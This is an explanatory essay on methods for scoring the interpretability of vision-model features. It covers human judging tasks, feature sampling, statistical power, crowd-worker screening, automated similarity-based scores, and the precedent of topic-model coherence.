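Random clicks would score 0.40 on average with m at 0.70, and 0.30 with m at 0.90, whereas their plain percentile p would average 0.5 on any heatmap. The chance level therefore differs between features because the formula ties the score to average heat. This probably did not create one of the study's main findings, that people did better on models whose features are active in small areas. For a click at a given percentile, a higher m always lowers the score, so the formula lowers the scores of such features. Teams that reuse the score should still report the average score of random clicks on each heatmap.

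Human judges don't click at random. They may be drawn to the main object in the picture, which is often a good guess even for someone who has ignored the explanation. The instructions warned participants that the target was not necessarily part of the main object, but we can't tell from the warning how often they clicked on it anyway.

The task also depends on the heatmaps. RISE produces both the heatmaps in the explanation and the answer key, so a judge who has learned the quirks of RISE could score well where RISE is wrong about the feature. Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. The two methods largely agreed on the hottest spot. When they treated the peak of each HSIC heatmap as a click and scored it against RISE, the median score was between 0.89 and 0.95 for every model. But people's median score was lower against HSIC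 than against RISE for all six models, by between 0.06 and 0.14, and one model dropped from second place to fourth.

The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.714. With only six models, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise about 11 per cent of the time if the orderings were unrelated (p = 0.11). This result is consistent with a stable ordering but doesn't establish one. Both methods work by disturbing the image and measuring the change in activation, so they may share errors that comparing them could not reveal.

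### Semanticity: describing the feature

In the semanticity task, the judge gets the same explanation, writes a short description of the feature, and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Free text has no answer key, so Colin and colleagues score the descriptions in two ways.

Plausibility measures whether the description fits the images. The researchers cut a 96-by-96-pixel square from each of the nine photographs, around the point where the feature activates most strongly. They use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn the squares and the description into lists of numbers. The score is the average similarity between the description and the nine squares. Using squares instead of whole photographs favors descriptions that go beyond naming the main object. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against the whole photographs, but 0.261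 and 0.29 against the squares.

Plausibility ranged only from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different feature averaged 0.19. The medians for the six models all lay between 0.253 and 0.274, so a difference of 0.01 is about half that range.

The score also depends on CLIP, which was one of the six models being tested. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other models that compare images with text. The new scores had correlations with the originals of 0.70 to 0.91 according to the detailed results, or 0.74 to 0.94 according to the main text. The broad pattern stayed the same, but CLIP's rank sometimes changed. It came third of six when scored by CLIP and fifth when scored by a model called BLIP. Changing the size of the squares had less effect, with correlations of 0.91 or more and no change in the order of the models.

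A more fundamental limit is that plausibility is judged on the same nine photographs the judge has just seen, so a description can fit all of them and still fail on the next image, as "bird" would for the feature that responds to a gripping foot. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model cannot establish whether a description captures the feature, and that the vision models they tested offer no reliable way to check a sentence against one of the models' own features. One remedy is to give the description to a second person and ask them to predict the feature's activation on new images.

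Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of descriptions of the same feature. This requires at least two descriptions per feature but no images, so it avoids CLIP's biases. However, agreement can be high even when the descriptions are wrong, for example if everyone mistakenly writes "bird".

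Confidence helps distinguish the ways a description can fail. When agreement and confidence are both low, the feature probably looked ambiguous to the judges. When plausibility is low but confidence is high, they probably saw a clear pattern that was not there. Confidence alone is a poor measure of interpretability, since its correlation across the six models was only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. In the forced-choice task, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found that confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when the references were natural photographs, but for at most two models when they were synthetic.

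## Choosing the features, the judges and the sample size

Each trial gives one person's answer about one feature. To score a whole network, researchers must also choose which of its thousands of features to test, whom to ask and how many answers to collect. These choices determine which features the score describes and how small a difference between two networks the study can detect.

### Which features to test

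*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine image networks. The researchers planned to test 84 neurons in each, and chose each neuron by picking a layer at random and then a neuron from that layer. Drawing at random from all neurons would have selected mostly from the later layers, which are usually larger in convolutional networks.

The scheme favours neurons in small layers. If one layer has 64 neurons and another has 2,048, each neuron in the smaller layer is 32 times as likely to be selected. The average score therefore gives every layer equal weight, regardless of its size. A team that wants the average over all neurons can weight each neuron's score by the size of its layer. The eligible layers also differed between designs. In GoogLeNet, the researchers used only the last layers of each block. In vision transformers, which treat an image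 as a sequence of patches, they used only one type of layer. A difference in score between the two designs may partly reflect this choice of layers.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues picked the features that mattered most to each model's decisions. The 1,000 category labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fall into 559 broader classes, and the researchers took one random photograph from each class. For every photograph, they selected the three sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the prediction of a simple classifier they had trained on the model's output. They measured a feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by how strongly the classifier's score responds to a small change in that activation. They excluded features active on more than 10 per cent of image patches.

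This gives 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model. The same feature can come up for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on labelled images. These are the features that matter most when a model classifies ImageNet photographs, which makes them a sensible choice for a claim about how well people can understand a model's decisions. Using the same photographs for every model keeps the choice of images from favouring one of them.

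The sample doesn't represent the whole dictionary, however. It covers 7 per cent of CLIP's features and 26 per cent of those of ViT-S, a smaller version of ViT-B. It also depends on the task. Engineers trained ViT-B and ViT-S to classify labelled photographs, whereas the other four models learned in other ways. If DINOv2 uses a feature mainly to outline objects, the scheme would seldom select it.

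### Neurons or dictionary features

A study that tests only neurons assumes that neurons are the right units to study. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* states this assumption and defends it by noting that people did better than chance. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment also suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. But neither result shows that neurons are better units than the directions an algorithm can find, and the choice of units can change which network looks more interpretable.

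The category-matched trials in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* used ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues repeated them on an older network called VGG16:

| Network | Accuracy, single neurons | Accuracy, directions found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The two networks are practically tied on neurons, but ResNet-50 leads by 3.6 percentage points on the other directions. The researchers attribute this difference to superposition. ResNet-50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45 on a scale where 1 means that a direction coincides with a single neuron, so ResNet-50 seems to spread its features over more neurons. If so, a neuron-only test would underrate it. The evidence for ResNet-50's lead is moderate, since the reported p-value of 0.016 is for a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

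How the researchers found the directions also matters. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization, rather than a sparse autoencoder, to describe the layer's activations on those images with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They therefore compared each neuron with the dominant theme among its own top images. If the neuron mixes several themes, picking out one of them should make the images more alike, so we should expect the direction to have some advantage. Colin and colleagues note that directions learned from a whole layer's activations still need testing.

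*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found neurons worse than another alternative, principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In the image network AlexNet, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations.

Dictionary features need justification because retraining a dictionary produces partly different features. For *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, from a different random starting point, on each of their six models. They called a feature stable if its cosine similarity with some feature in the second dictionary exceeded 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The share of stable features ranged from 50 per cent in CLIP to 84 per cent in DINOv2. When they recalculated the localizability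 scores from stable features alone, no model's score changed by more than 0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1. Only CLIP and DINOv3, whose original scores were 0.001 apart, swapped places in the ranking.

The order of the models changed less than the gaps between them. CLIP's lead over SigLIP, another model trained to match images with text, shrank from 0.083 to 0.021. The criterion for stability is also lenient, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two features that far apart could respond to noticeably different images. Nobody judged the features of the second dictionary, so the check shows only that unstable features did not cause the result, not that a new dictionary would get the same score.

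The dictionaries also captured different amounts of the models' activity, from about 71 per cent of the variance in the two supervised models to 90 per cent in SigLIP. Colin and colleagues point out that the supervised models scored well despite the worst reconstructions, so poor dictionaries cannot explain the low scores of the others. But the activity missing from the supervised models' dictionaries may be the part that people would find hardest to understand, which could explain why those models scored higher.

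### How many features, and how many answers about each

A power analysis calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* based its power analysis on a pilot in which the researchers and their lab colleagues answered questions about GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The results for the two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researchers considered a 10-point difference practically relevant. They needed 86 neurons per network to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it at a significance level of 0.01.

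They also wanted the standard error of each neuron's score to be no more than about 0.1, which led them to 30 answers per neuron. At 40 trials per participant, 86 neurons would have required 64.5 participants, so they settled for 84:

84 neurons × 30 answers = 2,520 trials = 63 participants × 40 trials

If people are right about a neuron in 80 per cent of 30 judgments, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 0.07. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 66 to 94 per cent, which is too wide to rank most individual neurons.

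Even this figure is optimistic, because it treats the 30 answers as independent. They come from 10 sets of images, each shown to three people. (The appendix says that the researchers created 20 sets and used 100, apparently a misprint for 10.) People who see the same misleading photograph tend to make the same mistake. If answers to the same set have a correlation of 0.2, the 30 answers carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the standard error rises to nearly 0.09.

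The average for a whole network is more precise than the score of any one neuron, but its precision depends mainly on the number of features:

standard error of the average = √(s²/n + v/(n × m))

Here n is the number of features, m is the number of answers about each, s is the standard deviation of the features' true scores, and v is the variance of single answers around their feature's true score. Extra answers about the same features shrink only the second term, while extra features shrink both. Suppose that s is 0.15, as in the pilot, and that people are right 80 per cent of the time on average, which makes v about 0.14. The same 2,520 answers could then give any of these results:

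| Features | Answers about each | Standard error, network average | Standard error, one feature at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 1.8 points | 7 points |
| 252 | 10 | 1.2 points | 13 points |
| 840 | 3 | 0.9 points | 23 points |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.8 points | 40 points |

Spreading the same number of answers over 840 features instead of 84 halves the error of the average score, and going beyond 840 adds little. But each feature then gets too few answers for its own score to be useful. A study should therefore spread its answers over many features when comparing networks, but not when looking for the interpretable features in one network.

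Colin and colleagues examined this trade-off in a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2. They used the average over all the data, 0.5555, as the reference. They then recalculated the average many times from random subsets and recorded how much the results varied. The last column below shows how much they should vary if the neurons came from the whole model:

| Neurons in the subset | Spread in the pilot | Expected spread for the whole model |
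|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

The pilot makes large subsets look too precise. Its figures are consistent with sampling without replacement, in which no neuron appears twice in a subset. A subset of 60 then contains three quarters of the reference neurons, so its average will be close to the reference average, and a subset of all 80 would match it exactly. The first two rows imply a standard deviation between neurons of about 0.098. An average over 60 neurons would typically differ from the whole model's average by 0.098/√60, or 0.013, which is about twice the spread in the pilot.

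Taken literally, part of the pilot favours collecting more data per neuron over testing more neurons. The average varied less with 30 neurons and all their data (0.014) than with all 80 neurons and three answers each about a single image (0.028). That would be a reason to cut neurons before cutting answers or images. The better argument for testing more features, which Colin and colleagues also make, is that extra features make the sample more representative, whereas extra answers only measure the chosen features more precisely. Their main study covered about 6,000 features with roughly 1.5 usable clicks each, which suits a comparison of models but can't show which individual features people understand.

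### Screening and paying the judges

Judges who don't pay attention pull every score towards chance. If a fifth of the judges guess and the rest are right 85 per cent of the time, the average is 78 per cent. The measured differences between networks also shrink by a fifth.

For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They admitted only workers from six countries who had at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99 per cent. Afterwards they rejected the answers of anyone who:

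- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- got fewer than four of five catch trials right (deliberately easy trials that test attention)
- took less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds overall
- chose the same position on the screen in more than 90 per cent of trials
- had taken part before.

76,000 of the 133,310 trials (57 per cent) passed every check. Of the 57,310 rejected, 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part.

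A single check would have let many guessers through, because someone who answers at random has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four of five two-choice catch trials right. Colin and colleagues used fewer checks and a different recruitment service, Prolific. Participants had to pass four of six practice trials and all four catch trials, and to finish within three standard deviations of the average time. Of about 440 people, 377 (86 per cent) passed. We can't tell from the two pass rates which screening worked better, because the platforms, tasks and rules differed.

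Screening can also inflate a score. Hard practice trials remove attentive people who find the task difficult, so the result describes only those who are good at it. Catch trials should be obvious to anyone looking at the screen. The 2023 data set includes the rejected answers, so other teams can check whether the conclusions depend on the exclusions.

The researchers paid each participant 2.79 dollars, aiming for 15 dollars an hour, even if the answers were rejected. The study cost around 12,000 dollars including fees, or about 16 cents per usable answer. They estimated that testing all roughly 7,000 neurons in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars. Colin and colleagues paid 2.95 dollars per participant, for a total of about 1,300 dollars before fees, or 10 cents per usable answer.

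### Getting more from each answer

Testing written explanations adds a further expense, because researchers who want to know whether "bird" describes a feature need people to label which images contain birds, including images that barely activate the feature. Most crowd studies avoid this by showing only the most activating images, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) names cost as a main reason. But such a study would accept "bird" for the feature that responds to a gripping foot, because the images that activate it most also contain birds.

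*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation, across 50,000 images, between a feature's activation and the presence of what its explanation describes. Labelling every image three times would cost about 600 dollars per explanation. A small random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare things. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, a sample of 180 will usually include none of them.

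They therefore use SigLIP to predict which images match the explanation, and sample an image more often if its activation and SigLIP's prediction suggest that it will strongly affect the correlation. To correct the resulting bias, they weight each image in inverse proportion to how much they oversampled it, so an image with 100 times the normal chance of selection counts a hundredth as much. They estimate that this reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

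They also combine the ratings differently. In their test, workers mislabelled about 23 per cent of images. Suppose that 5 per cent of images contain the described thing and that two of three workers say a particular image does. A majority vote would accept their answer. Bayes' rule also takes into account how rare the thing is, and gives a probability of only 15 per cent that the two workers are right. If all three workers say the image contains it, the probability is still only 66 per cent. Using these probabilities instead of majority votes cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

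Together, the two changes let the researchers test 1,000 explanations for 2,160 dollars instead of an estimated 90,000. The size of the saving is less certain. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), gave the two factors as 30 and 5, with a worker error rate of 13 per cent measured on only five neurons; the later test used ten. A team using the method should measure the error rate of its own judges on its own kind of material.

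Part of the saving also comes from relying on a model's predictions. In the cheapest version, the starting probability for each image is SigLIP's estimate instead of a fixed 5 per cent. The winning explanation method, Linear Explanations, also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was statistically significant on both networks when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but on neither network with a fixed starting probability (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The cheapest version's scores may therefore partly reward agreement with SigLIP. In the paper's tests, the mixture of human and model ratings was most accurate with 100 to 1,000 ratings per explanation, and human ratings alone were most accurate above that.

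### What nine or six models can show

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine networks, all of which scored around 80 per cent with natural photographs as references. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than the oldest, GoogLeNet, but most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that neither larger networks nor more training data makes neurons easier to interpret.

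The results support the narrower claim that large effects of scale are unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 points. The researchers planned for differences of 10 points and allowed for five tests, although nine networks form 36 pairs. With 84 neurons per network and a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 scored 80, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.5-point lead for the transformer to a 7.5-point lead for ResNet-50. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same certainty as a 10-point one would take about 340 neurons per network.

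Differences between studies can be just as large. When Colin and colleagues repeated the task on nearly the same ResNet-50 neurons, people scored 78.8 per cent instead of 83. They count this as a successful replication, which is reasonable for the claim that people do well above chance. But scores from separate studies shouldn't be ranked together, because this 4-point gap is larger than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The order of those two models also reverses when their scores are corrected for how well people do with uninformative references.

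The 2026 comparison found larger differences. In these results from Colin and colleagues, localizability runs from 0 to 100:

| Model | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
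| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. Each scored significantly below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size (p < 0.001). Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to foundation-style training in general, since it appears whether or not the training data includes text.

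Those p-values come from thousands of answers about six particular models. They are good evidence that ViT-B's selected features are easier to understand than DINOv2's, but much weaker evidence about supervised and foundation models as groups. If the kind of training made no difference, the two supervised models would still take the top two places with a probability of 1 in 15, or 0.067, so even a perfect separation of the groups would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. The choice of features may also have helped the supervised models, because it favoured features useful for classifying ImageNet photographs.

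Explaining the ranking is even harder. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three visual tasks. Their finding about features that are active in small areas rests on correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Models that group objects into broad categories as people do also scored higher. But the paper reports 33 such correlations across the same six models, and one or two would be significant by chance. Only the 0.99 correlation would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The researchers acknowledge that six models are also too few to separate properties that tend to occur together.

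Changing one property of a single model gives better evidence about causes. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared DINOv2 with a variant further trained to match human similarity judgements. The variant's features were significantly more interpretable than those of DINOv2 and DINOv3. This supports the idea that agreement with human categories helps, although one altered model isn't enough to show that the same change would work in other models.

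## Replacing human judges of images with a similarity model

Human answers are expensive, so researchers have tried to replace human judges with a program that measures how similar two images look. They assume that people answer forced-choice questions mainly by matching each query image to the panel it resembles.

### The Interpretability Index

The Interpretability Index of Klindt and colleagues is the average similarity over all pairs of the five images that most activate a feature. Suppose that two pictures of the same kind of thing have a similarity of 0.8 and two unrelated pictures have a similarity of 0.2. A feature whose top images are five cats scores 0.8. If the top images are three cats and two cars, four of the ten pairs match, and the score is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2)/10 = 0.44.

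For most of their analyses they used a similarity measure called LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained image network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. To check it against human judgments, they tested it on the forced-choice questions that people had answered about ResNet-50. For each query image, the program found the most similar of the nine strongly activating images, then selected the query with the closer match. In the earlier layers, its agreement with people reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, probably because early layers respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS captures well, while later layers respond to objects that can look very different from one photograph to the next.

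This is modest support for the index, partly because the check tested the program's choices rather than the average similarity of the top five images. Klindt and colleagues preferred the average because the program's accuracy was often too close to perfect to distinguish features well. When they applied the index to a ResNet-50 trained on a different collection of images, directions from a clustering algorithm averaged −0.0159 and those from the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188. The units are arbitrary, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether a person would notice the difference.

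### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues build their score directly from the forced-choice questions. They measure similarity with DreamSim, which combines several vision models and whose developers fine-tuned it on human judgements of which images look alike. It turns each image into a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The calculation has five steps:

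1. Average each query's similarity to the nine images in the strong panel, and do the same for the weak panel.
2. For each query, subtract the weak-panel average from the strong-panel average.
3. Subtract the wrong query's result from the correct query's result. Call this the gap, g.
4. Turn the gap into a probability of answering correctly: p = 1/(1 + e^(−k × g)), where k is a constant. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and larger gaps approach 1.
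5. Average p over 20 questions about the same unit.

Take the feature that responds to a bird's foot gripping a branch. Its strong panel shows perched birds, and its weak panel happens to show street scenes:

| Query | Similarity to strong panel | Similarity to weak panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin on a twig (correct) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Lorry (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The gap is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40. The resulting probability depends on k, and the published formula seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the gap by k = 0.16, as does the earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). This gives the robin question a probability of only 0.52. Even the largest possible gap, 4, would give 0.65, yet the researchers report units that average 0.99.

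Dividing by 0.16 solves the problem. The robin question then gets 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)) = 0.92, and a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 0.74, which is large but possible. The researchers presumably divided, but anyone who implements the printed formula will get scores only slightly above 0.5.

They chose the constant by matching the range of human scores on a random 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. The constant mostly stretches or compresses the scale, so fitting it this way can't have created much of the score's agreement with people, but it does affect what the scores mean. If DreamSim picked the correct image in all 20 questions with a gap of 0.05 each time, the unit would score 0.58, whereas the same answers from a person would give it a score of 1. A machine score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the program got 80 per cent of the questions right. Grading answers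 by their margin lets the score separate units on which the program makes no mistakes, which Klindt and colleagues had difficulty doing.

### Agreement with existing human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared their score with the human answers collected for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The correlation between machine and human scores was 0.98 when they were averaged over each model's units and 0.80 for individual units.

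The correlation across models is less impressive than it looks. It covers 14 conditions because two of the nine models were tested in several versions of the experiment. The plotted human averages seem to range from about 0.6 to 0.9, but all nine models scored around 80 per cent on the standard questions with natural photographs, so some of the agreement probably comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. Two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also did well across models, but their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70. Errors about single units largely cancel out in a model's average, so a team testing whether a program judges features as people do should look at individual features.

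Even a perfect program could not reach a correlation of 1 for individual units, because each human score comes from only about 30 answers and contains random error. The highest correlation that any predictor could reach is the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = s/√(s² + v/m)

Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time on average and each unit gets 30 answers (m = 30). If the standard deviation of the true scores, s, is 10 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.82. If s is 15 points, the ceiling rises to 0.91, because the same random error matters less when the units differ more.

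Zimmermann and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.82, which would make 0.80 almost perfect. They estimated it by simulation, treating each unit's measured human score as the true probability of a correct answer and drawing new answers at random. But the measured scores already contain random error, and the simulation treats some of that error as real differences between units, which tends to make the ceiling too high. The appendix's description of the last step is also puzzling. It says they correlated the simulated human scores with the machine scores, but adding noise to the human scores should lower that correlation below 0.80, not raise it to 0.82.

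The ceiling is therefore a rough figure. A safer method is to split each unit's real answers into two random halves, measure how well the halves agree, and use that agreement to estimate the ceiling for the full set. If the ceiling is near 0.82, the existing human data can show little further improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers might need more human answers to show that a new similarity measure is better than DreamSim.

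### A prediction made in advance

A score can fit existing data for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore calculated it for the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged. From each network they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. After choosing these units, they recruited 236 people to answer forced-choice questions about them.

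People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard. The randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between, and the differences between the groups were statistically significant. The human averages were also close to the predicted ones. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because it tests the kind of falsifiable prediction that Leavitt and Morcos ask for.

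The experiment provides less evidence about units with middling scores. Machine and human scores for the new units correlated at 0.85, but a sample of extremes produces a higher correlation than a random one, so this isn't an improvement on 0.80. The result supports using the score to find the worst features in a network, but choosing between two dictionaries that score 0.85 and 0.88 requires a test in that range. Zimmermann and colleagues call the experiment causal, but they selected existing units without altering any, so it tests the score's predictions and not what makes a unit interpretable.

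### Faults that the score can inherit

All of this evidence treats human performance on the forced-choice task as the truth. If people can answer the questions without understanding the feature, a program that imitates them well will earn credit for the same thing. We can see how by rearranging the gap from the robin example:

- The robin resembles the strong panel more than the lorry does: 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.
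- The lorry resembles the weak panel more than the robin does: 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

The two parts add up to the gap of 0.40. The second part is elimination, since it depends only on what the feature does not respond to. If the images in the strong panel resembled both queries equally, the first part would be zero, but the second would still give a probability of 0.72. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, people also beat chance when the strong panel was almost uninformative. Comparing the program with people on the original task can't reveal this fault, because both benefit from elimination.

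Superficial resemblance between images can also raise the score. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored above chance before training, when its weights were random. Its units' top images suggested that the units depended heavily on colour. Sensitivity to a random mixture of colours is a real property of a unit, and a person might be able to predict it, but few researchers would count it as something the network has learned. A team can measure how much of the total score this explains by subtracting the score of an untrained copy of the network.

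The opposite error is also possible because DreamSim compares whole photographs and may miss a theme such as gripping. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reduces this problem by cropping each image to the part that matters to the feature before measuring similarity.

A more independent check would compare the Machine Interpretability Score with human performance on a task that has no second image to rule out. For example, researchers could calculate the score for the roughly 6,000 features in the localizability experiment and see whether it predicts how accurately people clicked.

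### Scoring 835 models

Scoring the units of all 835 image models took about 1,000 GPU hours, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that a human study of the same size would cost more than a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about the same in every model, so most of the differences came from the worst units. In the models with the most variable units, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5.

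Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human comparisons showed no such relation, but they would probably have missed one of this size because they covered only nine models in one case and six in the other. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 with nine models and about 0.81 with six.

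With 835 models, random error is a minor concern, although many of the models are variants of the same designs and not independent cases. A bias in DreamSim is more serious because adding models does not reduce it. In a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues followed through training, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to understand. But the score might also decline because DreamSim is worse than people at recognising complex themes. Human judges could settle this by answering questions about early and late versions of the same network.

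Comparisons between layers have a similar weakness. The researchers found higher scores in wider layers and, for most of a network's depth, in later ones. They see the first result as a hint that superposition matters, since neurons in a wide layer don't have to share features as much. However, LPIPS matched human judgments much better in some layers than in others, and the correlation of 0.80 for DreamSim pools units from all layers. Before interpreting a difference between two layers, a team should check that the score matches human judgments equally well in both.

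### Uses beyond the original test

People had judged only single neurons in image networks, but researchers have since used similarity scores beyond those neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues scored sparse autoencoder features in two networks. In one layer of GoogLeNet, where the neurons already averaged 0.91, the autoencoders brought no clear benefit. In a layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 for neurons to as much as 0.922 for a dictionary ten times as large. Nobody judged those features in the study, so we don't know whether people would agree with the scores.

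*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the score to neurons recorded in the brain and to three language models. For the language models, the researchers used single words as inputs and measured similarity with the word representations of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They chose a text-based measure to avoid circularity, but GPT-2 small was also one of the three models studied, so it was scored partly against its own word representations. The human tests with photographs provide no evidence that the method works for words.

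*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the idea behind the Interpretability Index but applies it to every image in a collection instead of the top five. It weights each pair of images by the product of their activations, so pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly count most. The printed formula then divides by the number of all pairs, but the reported scores must have been divided by the total weight instead. If a feature is active on 1 per cent of images, only about one pair in 10,000 has any weight, so the printed formula could not give a score above 0.0001, yet the reported scores go up to 1.00.

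The researchers tested this score on 71 people, who saw the top images of two features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 93.5 per cent when the two scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 55.7 per cent when they were less than 0.1 apart, so small differences in the score barely predict which set people will choose. The task also asked whether the images belong together, which is different from asking whether people can predict the feature's response to a new image.

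In the same work, the best neurons in the original model scored 0.01, while the best features of even the smallest dictionaries scored 0.57 or more. Part of this gap may come from how often the units are active. A neuron that responds at least slightly to most images gives weight to nearly every pair of images, including many unrelated pairs, while a sparse feature gives weight to only a few. A dictionary feature could reach 1.00 by responding only to a handful of near-duplicates.

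*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) avoids using an outside similarity model such as DreamSim. It describes each image by the set of dictionary features the image activates, and scores a feature higher if the images that activate it have more features in common than not. The score therefore depends on the dictionary under test. If a dictionary contained ten near-copies of every feature, any two images that activated one copy would also share the other nine, and the score would rise even though the features were no easier to understand.

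### A precedent from topic models

Text researchers have already made a similar change from human to automated scoring. A topic model is a program that sorts the words in a large collection of documents into topics, such as one containing "film", "theater" and "director". For years, researchers judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words in new documents, and assumed that the topics made sense to people.

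Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested that assumption with a task called word intrusion. A person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and has to find the intruder. It is easy to find in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people almost have to guess if the topic's words have nothing in common. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. People did worst on topics from the model that usually predicted new documents best.

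Human tests were slow and expensive, so researchers looked for an automated substitute. The usual choice was coherence, which is higher when a topic's top words appear near each other in a reference collection more often than their individual frequencies would suggest. Coherence correlated with human judgements of the topics that programs produced at the time, and developers came to rely on it. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on newer topic models built with neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics without having tested the claim on people.

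Hoyle and colleagues then compared one older model with two neural ones. They tried many settings for each and kept the version with the highest coherence. There were clear winners on the automated measure but not in people's ratings or word-intrusion answers. The researchers had suspected this would happen because neural topic models often use word representations that are mathematically close to the co-occurrence statistics behind the coherence measure. Such a model can score higher on coherence without producing topics that people understand better. Some of the new coherence scores were also far higher than any in the data that had originally linked coherence to human judgement.

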